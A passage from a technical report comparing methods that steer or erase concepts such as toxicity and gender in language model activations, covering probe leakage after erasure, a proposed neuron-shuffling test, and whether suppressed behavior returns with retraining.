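The example also works with continuous activations. Suppose each unit keeps its sign but gets a random magnitude, the absolute value of a standard Gaussian drawn separately for each unit. Any two units are then independent standard Gaussians in both classes, but the sign of the product of all three still identifies the class. Even a method that matched every marginal and pairwise copula would leave this difference.

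A layer of 2,304 neurons has about two billion triples of neurons, so no method could match them one at a time. The alternatives are to move different regions of activation space separately or to minimize a distance that covers dependence of every order.

### Moving clusters separately

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* takes the regional approach. It groups the source activations into clusters with centers a_i and the target activations into clusters with centers b_j. It then chooses how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster, P_ij, so that the total of P_ij‖a_i − b_j‖² is small, with a second term that discourages all-or-nothing assignments. The steered activation is

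T(h) = h + Σ_ij w_ij(h)(b_j − a_i),

where the weights w_ij(h) are proportional to P_ij exp(−‖h − a_i‖²/2σ²) and sum to one. An activation near a_i therefore moves mostly by the shifts that belong to cluster i.

The theory behind *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* models each class as a mixture of Gaussians and would use MiMiC's matrix for each pair of clusters. The method drops these matrices because full covariances are noisy to estimate and take a lot of computation to use, and it assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances. If each activation moved only with its nearest cluster, the class means would still match after steering. Because the method uses smooth weights, the means match only approximately. The covariances and marginals are not guaranteed to match.

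This method works poorly on the Gaussian pair. With two clusters per class, the toxic centers lie along the line A = B and the non-toxic centers along A = −B. Every toxic center is equally far from both non-toxic centers, so the method sends half of each toxic cluster to each non-toxic center, and the average destination is the origin. If each activation moves with its nearest cluster, the correlation falls only from 0.8 to about 0.53, and each neuron's variance falls from 1 to 0.43, so the marginals that matched before steering no longer match. More clusters would help, but would leave fewer sentences for estimating each center.

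The method may still suit real activations better than one global shift would, since there are different kinds of toxic sentences. Its designers report that it reduced toxic output more than earlier methods without raising perplexity or lowering scores on other tasks.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses individual activations instead of clusters. It starts from a Schrödinger bridge, the random process closest to Brownian motion that begins with the source distribution and ends with the target distribution. The exact bridge would match the whole joint distribution, but the steering rule only approximates it, so a match isn't guaranteed. The rule pulls an activation toward nearby target examples and pushes it away from source examples, while keeping the activation's length constant.

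### Making whole distributions indistinguishable

Erasure methods pursue independence more directly. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) present in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for directions along which the classes already have nearly the same joint distribution and discards all others. It learns a matrix U whose r columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces each activation vector h with UUᵀh. The loss is

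MMD²(toxic, non-toxic) + γ‖UᵀU − I‖_F²,

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected classes, computed with Gaussian kernels, and the second term keeps the directions perpendicular. If the MMD reaches zero on the true distributions, no probe of any kind can recover the concept. Training minimizes an estimate from samples and needn't get there.

LEOPARD can erase the class from the three-switch example by dropping any one unit, because the other two carry no information about it. For the Gaussian pair, it can keep only A or only B. Exact erasure can discard far more in a larger layer. In the example with a thousand neurons and pairwise correlations of 0.01 on toxic inputs, it can keep only one direction. Discarding just the sum of the neurons keeps 999 directions, and the best probe on those is about 54% accurate, so it makes sense to tolerate a small difference between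 the classes.

The loss also weights some differences more than others. At the basic kernel width given by LEOPARD's rule, the three switches have an MMD² of 0.011. If one unit alone identified the class, MMD² would be 0.418, although a probe could identify the class perfectly in both cases. LEOPARD adds narrower kernels, which respond more strongly to the three-way pattern in this small example.

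A probe's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies fell from 99.4% to 55.9% when LEOPARD kept 150 of 768 dimensions, and to 54.1% when it kept 50. Guessing gives 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5% with 150 dimensions and 54.1% with 50. Both results come from a version of LEOPARD that first removes the difference in means with LEACE, which let it keep more dimensions for the same degree of erasure.

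The projection worked less well on tweets. Even with only 15 dimensions left, a probe predicted the writer's dialect 57.2% of the time, against 50% by chance, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. An earlier method that uses a nonlinear network did better, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. A projection can only remove directions, and a concept that the model encodes in a curved or many-way pattern may involve many of them.

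Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to do the editing. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activations and functions of the concept. For a concept with two values in proportions p and 1 − p, and the simplest kernel on the labels, it reduces to

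HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² MMD².

So for toxicity the two methods measure the same distance and differ in the kind of edit they allow. Obliviator trains a network to minimize the HSIC between its output and the concept, minus weighted HSIC terms between its output and the information to be kept. That information includes labels for the downstream task if they are available. The method repeats this over several rounds, and between rounds it selects features that correlate with the information to be kept and not with the concept.

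With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, an HSIC of zero implies independence. As with LEOPARD, this holds for the true distributions, but training uses samples and an approximate kernel. Akbari and colleagues also show how easily one can mistake a failed probe for proof of independence. After they applied a simpler version of their method, neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks could recover it too once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions.

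The full method brought probes of both kinds close to chance. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors took about 480 seconds, 320 of which went into lowering probe accuracy from 60% to chance. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) also note in *MANCE* that the method's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it can't always be put back into the model for steering.

### Reconstructing activations from content and a label

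Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. The encoder e turns an activation vector X into a code Z. The decoder d gets the code and the concept label C, and tries to rebuild X. The loss is

average of ‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, C).

Since the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The HSIC term penalizes any information about the label that remains in the code, and the reconstruction term preserves everything else.

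The guarantee has a short proof. If Z is a function of X and is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. Perfect reconstruction means that Z and C determine X, so the last term is zero. The code then holds as much information about X as any function of X that is independent of C could hold. The proof is for discrete variables, and it describes a network that has reached both goals, without showing that training reaches them.

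The two switches from the start of the report meet both conditions. The encoder can keep unit A and drop unit B. The decoder can then compute B from A and the label, because the units agree on toxic sentences and disagree on non-toxic ones. To steer a toxic sentence, we keep its code but give the decoder the label "non-toxic", which flips B. But the encoder could just as well have kept B, and steering would then flip A. Simai and colleagues need an extra assumption to rule out such ties when they prove that steering changes only the concept.

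They also assume that every activation vector comes from a unique combination of the concept and some remaining content, and that this content is independent of the concept. The first assumption implies that the activations determine the concept exactly. This nearly holds for gender in BERT's vectors, where a probe predicts gender with 99.4% accuracy. It fails for the Gaussian pair, where any vector can occur in both classes. Perfect reconstruction requires an invertible encoder, which preserves the difference between the classes, so it conflicts with removing the concept.

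The table compares results on BERT's vectors for the biographies. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, given profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
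| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder preserved much more information about professions at a similar level of erasure. However, the method's designers made the comparison, and LEOPARD's figures come from weaker probes, which may understate how much gender information was left.

Even here the code isn't fully independent of the concept. A statistical test on edited tweet vectors detected no dependence on dialect in samples of 1,000 tweets, but in samples of 5,000 it detected dependence in 13 of 20 cases on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. On unedited vectors, it detected dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets.

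Steering with the autoencoder needed a compromise. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's last hidden vector with the decoder's output at every token, perplexity rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding the vectors without changing the label did about as much damage, so the fault lay in reconstruction errors. They therefore add only the difference that the label makes:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)].

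With β = 1, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.8, slightly better than MiMiC, which stayed equally close to the topic. But h′ contains the original vector h, so the guarantee about the code doesn't cover what probes can recover from h′.

Full replacement discards information. A fresh probe recovered toxicity from Qwen's unedited vectors with 86.8% accuracy and from the replaced vectors with 77.1%. For MiMiC, accuracy was 71.3%, but applying the inverse of MiMiC's map before training the probe raised it to 84.9%. Inverting a map can't add information, so the first probe was far from the best possible one. After mean matching, accuracy was 99.2%, higher than on the unedited vectors, presumably because the edit itself marked the toxic vectors.

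### What independence costs

Completely removing a concept from activations also removes some of the useful content that correlates with it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and 80% of the happy ones but only 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. If the edited activations are independent of dialect, any classifier that uses them must predict "happy" for the same share q of tweets in each dialect. In African-American English, 80% of the tweets are happy, so the classifier's error rate is at least |0.8 − q|. In the other dialect, 20% are happy, so its error rate is at least |q − 0.2|. These error rates average at least 0.3, so accuracy on this dataset can't exceed 70%, even if the original activations identified sentiment perfectly.

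Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on tweets with this kind of imbalance until a probe could predict dialect only 55% of the time. Sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8% with the 80/20 imbalance, but only from 75.4% to 74.5% with balanced data. They attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of dependence in skewed samples, but some of it would remain even with a perfect estimate.

The same conflict arises with toxicity. In Simai and colleagues' data, the topic of a prompt alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If 30% of toxic prompts and 10% of non-toxic ones were about politics, a steering method that matched the joint distributions exactly would have to make some political prompts look like prompts about something else. The model would then write less toxic text partly because its activations no longer reflected what the user asked.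 Choosing source and target sentences with the same mix of topics could reduce this problem.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training the autoencoder on BERT's vectors took about 550 seconds on one GPU, and Simai and colleagues estimate about 1,500 seconds for a long run of Obliviator on the same GPU. LinEAS needed 564 seconds in its own tests, but it steers a whole model, while the autoencoder edits one vector per text. LEOPARD compares all pairs of activations in a batch, so a batch of 8,192 requires 67 million distances.

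The larger drawback is the amount of data needed. The biography dataset has about 400,000 texts, whereas LinEAS used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments. MiMiC's formula requires full-rank covariance matrices, so it needs more sentences than neurons, and in practice many more. Suppose 768 independent neurons all have variance 1, and their covariance matrix is estimated from 7,680 sentences, ten per neuron. Some directions will appear to have a variance of about 0.47 and others about 1.73, so MiMiC would stretch and shrink directions that need no correction. The estimated variance of a single neuron would typically be off by only 1.6%. For Llama-2, Singh and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 768 dimensions, which isn't an option when the model has to continue from the edited vector.

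MiMiC and a fixed steering vector scored almost the same on Qwen, which also suggests that correcting the covariances may add little if the aim is only less toxic output. If examples are also scarce, this favors per-neuron maps.

Avitan and colleagues take a middle course, beginning their erasure method by removing the difference in means and then at most two directions along which the covariances differ most. In the thousand-neuron example, nearly all of the difference lies along one direction, the sum. With 500 toxic sentences, the direction of greatest variance in the sample would have a cosine of about 0.9 with the true one. Removing this estimated direction from all inputs would lower the best probe's accuracy from 76% to a little over 60%. With 32 sentences, the cosine would be only about 0.4, and most of the difference would remain.

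## What probes find after steering and erasure

The evidence from probes is indirect, because a literature search found no study that steers a model with Activation Transport or LinEAS and then trains new probes on its activations to find out what per-neuron matching leaves behind. The main papers on both methods report how often the steered model writes toxic text and how much general ability it keeps. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reran Linear-AcT as a baseline for a newer method, at one layer and at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and compared how well the methods steer.

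If a method applies the same invertible map to every input, the best probe trained on the edited activations is exactly as accurate as the best probe trained on the originals, so no experiment is needed. The outcome is uncertain when a method edits only toxic inputs. In the closest measurement, Simai and colleagues undid MiMiC's map, and a new probe then recovered toxicity almost as well as from unedited vectors.

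### Old probes and new ones

A probe trained before an edit shows only whether the edit moved activations across the old boundary. Activations can cross it and still be wrong, as Simai and colleagues showed in a test on artificial data. They knew what each vector should look like after a change of concept. Their method assumes that the rest of the content doesn't depend on the concept, and they gradually increased that dependence. At every level, a classifier accepted all the converted vectors as examples of the new concept, while the vectors' average squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.206.

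Training a new probe after the edit goes back to Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to encode tweets so that a second network, the adversary, could not predict the writer's demographic attributes from the encoding. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, and this classifier recovered the attributes well above chance.

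In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued more bluntly that methods for removing gender bias from word vectors hide it. These methods measured a word's bias by its position along a gender direction, roughly the difference between "he" and "she", and set that position to zero. Afterward, words with the same gender stereotype still lay close to one another, and a classifier could still tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones. Because the edit and the measurement used the same direction, a good score was guaranteed. A low LinEAS loss has the same weakness as evidence, because it measures only the single-neuron distributions that the method adjusts.

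### After matching means and covariances

Avitan and colleagues trained new nonlinear probes on 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. They took vectors from the middle layer of each model and tried to erase three concepts: whether an answer is sycophantic, the gender of the person in a short biography, and whether a response is safe. After each stage of erasure, they trained a small neural network on 7,200 edited vectors and tested it on 2,400 others. These are the average accuracies over the 13 models:

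| Concept | Guessing the more common class | Means matched (LEACE) | Two covariance directions also removed | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Matching the means gives linear guardedness, yet a nonlinear probe was still 13 to 22 percentage points better than guessing. For sycophancy, most of what remained lay in the two directions where the classes' covariances differed most. In Mistral-7B, removing those directions lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, no better than guessing. For gender and safety, the result depended heavily on the model:

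| Model | Gender, means matched | Gender, covariance step added | Safety, means matched | Safety, covariance step added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.9% | 68.4% | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.7% | 78.3% | 71.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 60.6% | 58.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 79.4% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.1% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 81.1% |

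The gender result for Gemma-3-12B can't be an accurate measure of how much gender information remains. The probe's accuracy rose from 53.9% after LEACE to 60.6% after the covariance step, but that step only applies a fixed projection to LEACE's output, so it can't add information about gender. The first probe must have failed to detect some information that was already there. These probes trained for at most 200 steps, and the other figures in the table may also be too low.

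The experiments also don't show how much leakage comes from dependence between neurons. LEACE can leave a neuron with different variances in the two classes. Per-neuron matching would correct that, so some of the 20-point gender leakage may come from differences in single neurons' distributions. The leakage that remains after the covariance step could come from a difference in shape, a three-way pattern like the one in the three switches, or a covariance difference spread over many directions. Avitan and colleagues found that removing more than two directions didn't reduce leakage further, so a few more strong directions are unlikely to explain it.

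The final stage trains a neural network probe to predict the concept and finds, for each vector, the direction that changes the prediction fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, and shrinks the vector's component along that part. It takes 60 such steps, retraining the probe every eight, and each step moves a vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to its nearest neighbors. When Avitan and colleagues dropped the restriction to natural variation, 6 to 10 points of leakage remained on average.

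With the restriction, leakage fell to about zero, and accuracy at predicting professions from the biographies fell by only 1.4 points. This is a strong result, but there are two reasons to doubt that the concept was completely gone. First, the probe used for testing, with 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, was weaker than the network that guided the erasure, which had 512 hidden units and 800 steps. Second, in the earlier experiments with Obliviator's simpler version, a support vector machine recovered a concept that neural networks had missed.

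Avitan and colleagues also reported the step where the probe's accuracy on the test data was closest to guessing, as long as accuracy elsewhere hadn't fallen beyond a set limit. With 2,400 test vectors, the accuracy of random guessing would typically differ from its expected value by about a percentage point. Most of the final figures are within a tenth of a point of the majority class's share, which suggests either that this selection helped or that the probes predicted the same class for every vector.

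### Leakage within groups

A concept can seem gone from a whole dataset and still be easy to recover within parts of it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested seven erasure methods on four datasets, each with a task label to preserve and a concept to erase. They kept only settings where a linear probe trained on the whole dataset had a balanced accuracy below 55%. They then trained separate linear probes within each task class and a neural network on the whole dataset.

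The table converts their results to balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Task and erased concept | Linear within classes, LEACE | Linear within classes, Obliviator | Neural network, unedited | Neural network, LEACE | Neural network, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type; background of the photo | 86.2% | 81.6% | 89.9% | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 97.5% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
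| Tweet mentions a user; dialect | 69.1% | 65.4% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Toxic comment; mentions gender or orientation | 66.7% | 62.1% | 71.4% | 68.0% | 60.7% |

LEACE barely hindered the neural network on the first three datasets. Obliviator did somewhat better, but this isn't a test of its full strength, because Pont and Garth chose the settings that best preserved the task among those that passed the linear test.

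A small example shows how a concept can disappear overall and survive within groups. Suppose neuron A is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, neuron B is 1 for men and 0 for women, and both have a little noise. If 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, the average man and the average woman differ by 0.8 in A and by 1 in B. The only linear score that LEACE can leave is then A − 0.8B, or a multiple of it. Its averages are:

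| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.2 | 1 |
| Nurses | −0.8 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Logistic regression on the whole dataset cannot predict gender from this score, even though the score clearly separates men from women among surgeons. The groups alternate between men and women as the score increases, so a nonlinear probe can recover gender even without knowing the profession.

Per-neuron matching has the same problem. It compares all toxic sentences with all non-toxic ones, whatever they are about. A neuron could have the same overall distribution in both classes even if toxicity raises its activation in sentences about politics and lowers it in sentences about sport. Given the topic, a probe could then detect toxicity from that neuron alone. Later layers usually have access to the topic too, since the model needs it to write a relevant continuation. In the joint distribution,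 the two classes differ in how this neuron varies with the neurons that represent the topic.

### A test that attributes leakage to dependence

If a new probe recovers toxicity after per-neuron matching, the cause could be marginals that a straight-line map failed to match, or dependence between neurons. The test proposed below would help separate these causes. Its expected results come from calculation, not from experiments.

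1. Collect one activation vector from each steered toxic sentence and each unsteered non-toxic sentence, and split them into training and test sets.
2. Train a probe and measure its accuracy on the test set.
3. Within each class, shuffle each neuron's values across sentences, using a different random order for each neuron. Do this separately for the training and test sets.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the shuffled training set and measure its accuracy on the shuffled test set.

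Because the shuffling stays within each class, it preserves each class's marginals and removes only the dependence. For the examples used so far, the best probe would have these accuracies:

| Difference between the classes | Before shuffling | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Two switches that agree or disagree | 100% | 50% |
| Gaussian pair with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 | 79.5% | 50% |
| Thousand neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.01 and 0 | 76% | 50% |
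| One neuron with a long tail of high or low values | 77% | 77% |

If the probe beats chance on the original vectors but not on the shuffled ones, the leakage comes from dependence between neurons. If it also beats chance on the shuffled vectors, some marginals still differ, and the next step is to correct them with something like the exact quantile map and rerun the test.

The difference between probe accuracy before and after shuffling does not measure the share due to dependence, because shuffling can raise accuracy as well as lower it. Suppose a thousand Gaussian neurons with variance 1 each have means that differ by 0.05 between the classes, and every pair has correlation 0.5 in both classes. The best probe is only 51.4% accurate, because the neurons mostly rise and fall together and a thousand of them provide little more evidence than two. Shuffling makes the neurons independent, so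 their small differences add up and the best probe reaches 78.5%. The shuffled data therefore provide a sensitive check for unmatched marginals.

A second version of the test keeps the dependence between neurons but removes the differences in their marginals. It replaces each activation with its rank among the values that the same neuron took in the same class. Every neuron then has the same distribution in both classes, so if a probe still succeeds, it must be using the dependence. The classes need equal numbers of sentences. With 500 sentences in one and 400 in the other, the ranks, as fractions of class size, would be multiples of 1/500 and 1/400, and a flexible probe could identify the class from the spacing.

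If the probe failed on the original vectors, that would prove less than a success, because the leftover dependence may be too weak to detect with the available data, or the probe may be unable to learn products of activations. To check, one can add a known correlation to one class and measure how large it must be before the probe detects it. The first step also depends on comparing against unedited non-toxic sentences. If the method had edited them too, the marginals would differ by design, and the shuffled probe would succeed for that reason alone.

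Running the same test on the vectors that LEACE edited in the experiments by Avitan and colleagues could show whether the marginals alone are enough to reveal gender.

### Clean output from a model that still represents the concept

Another way to suppress a concept is to tell the model not to mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid concepts such as a white bear, and excluded replies that mentioned them anyway. They trained linear probes to detect each concept at every layer, then compared the probes' scores, which run from 0 to 1, with the scores on matched prompts where the concept never came up.

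At the last token of the text, the prohibition raised the score by up to 0.28 in layer 3, and the effect faded in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, the effect reached 0.63 in layer 1 and stayed high through most of the network, which is unsurprising because the average includes the tokens that name the forbidden concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also tried prohibitions that only described the concept, and these raised the scores by up to 0.53 in layer 32. That rules out simple word matching as the explanation, although describing a polar bear still introduces the concept into the prompt.

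This experiment tests instructions rather than steering. An instruction puts the concept into the input, where the model has to process it to comply, while a steering map changes activations without adding anything to the input. In both cases, a reply that leaves out the concept is poor evidence about the activations behind it. The fading at the last token is also consistent with a model that detects the concept early and then suppresses it, which may be all that a user wants.

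*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a similar result when editing activations. Removing one direction strongly affected which language a model wrote in, at least in some settings, but didn't completely erase the language's identity, so the direction was only part of how the model represented language.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed one check, which gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones may show only that it can memorize words. A toxicity probe, for example, might memorize a list of insults.

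That matters for deciding whether the model represents toxicity as a concept. It matters less for recovery, because if the activations still show which insults a sentence contains, they also show that it is toxic.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2020 to test directly whether a model uses a property. The method removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property.

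Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, compared the information that can be decoded from a network with the information it uses. They trained small networks on artificial sequences, each of which depended on one variable that mattered for a later task and another that didn't. To measure use, they swapped two histories that differed only in the irrelevant variable and recorded how much the network's decision changed. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, the decision's sensitivity to the irrelevant variable fell to 15% of its original level, but the part of that variable that helps to predict the next token was still 98% as decodable as before.

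Several researchers have tried to settle the question by steering along a probe's own direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, steered small transformers that predicted sequences generated by simple rules. Their probes could read how strongly the evidence favored a certain kind of rule, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the predictions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that should make answers more accurate, and none produced a consistent change, although the tests were small.

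The network may still use the information despite these failures, because the direction that best detects a signal can differ from the direction in which the signal moves the activations. Suppose neuron A contains a signal plus some noise, and neuron B contains only the same noise. The best linear probe computes A − B, which cancels the noise. When the signal rises naturally, only A changes. A later layer that computes A + B would respond to the signal, but steering along the probe's direction wouldn't change its output, because that raises A and lowers B by the same amount.

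This seems to have happened in the small transformers. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular to the directions in which the activations varied with the evidence, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06. Pushing the activations along the evidence directions changed the predictions, while random pushes of the same size did not. But the pushes had to be stronger than Li, Chen and colleagues had specified in advance, so no direction met their criterion.

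Steering can also fail because later layers undo it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push along a probe's direction at one layer disappeared within a few layers and didn't change the model's behavior. The same kind of push applied at a range of layers lasted to the output.

The information that probes detect also overlaps considerably with what models use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The restricted probes had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes, and steered the models much better. So most of what the ordinary probes could detect was also available in directions that mattered to the model. However, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions, found that a direction chosen for how well it separated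 the cases steered the model poorly.

None of these steering experiments can show whether a model uses leftover dependence between neurons, because adding a fixed vector to every activation leaves the copula unchanged. The grafting test described earlier is more suitable.

### Whether suppressed behavior returns with training

Anyone who can delete the steering step can restore a steered model's old behavior without retraining it. Retraining becomes relevant when a developer folds the maps into the weights and publishes only the edited model. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, undoing a full set of per-neuron maps would then mean relearning at most 4,608 numbers, a slope and an intercept for each neuron. A short period of training on toxic text would probably be enough, though this is a guess based on the form of the edit.

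Li, Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about suppression through training. They took transformers that had learned from data in which a quarter of the sequences followed the richer kind of rule, and trained them for another 20,000 steps without any such sequences. Afterward, the networks behaved as if the chance of meeting one was less than one in ten million. A probe could still read the evidence for a rule from the activations, explaining 84% of the variance, compared with 90% in networks that had continued on the original data. When training on the original data resumed, the old behavior came back within 200 to 600 steps.

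Such a fast recovery suggests that the later training suppressed the ability without removing it. Confirming this would require a comparison with how fast a network that has never seen the rules learns them. These networks were also tiny, with about 4.8 million parameters, and language models may behave differently. Deeb and Roger applied their 2024 test to methods meant to make full-sized models forget facts. Training on some of the forgotten facts recovered 88% of the original accuracy on others.

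Training can erase information, but this seems to take sustained pressure. In experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues, rewarding a network for something else was not enough. Information became nearly undecodable only after 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks weights that the training objective doesn't maintain. Even then, this happened only to information that neither the task nor next-token prediction required. Next-token prediction probably does require information about toxicity, because a model has to recognize toxic language in ordinary internet text to predict what follows it.

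Folding a projection such as LEACE into the weights would make the behavior somewhat harder to restore than folding in per-neuron maps, since later layers can't recover the component that the projection removes. But earlier layers would still compute any information about toxicity that they computed before, and further training could make them encode it in a direction that the projection keeps.
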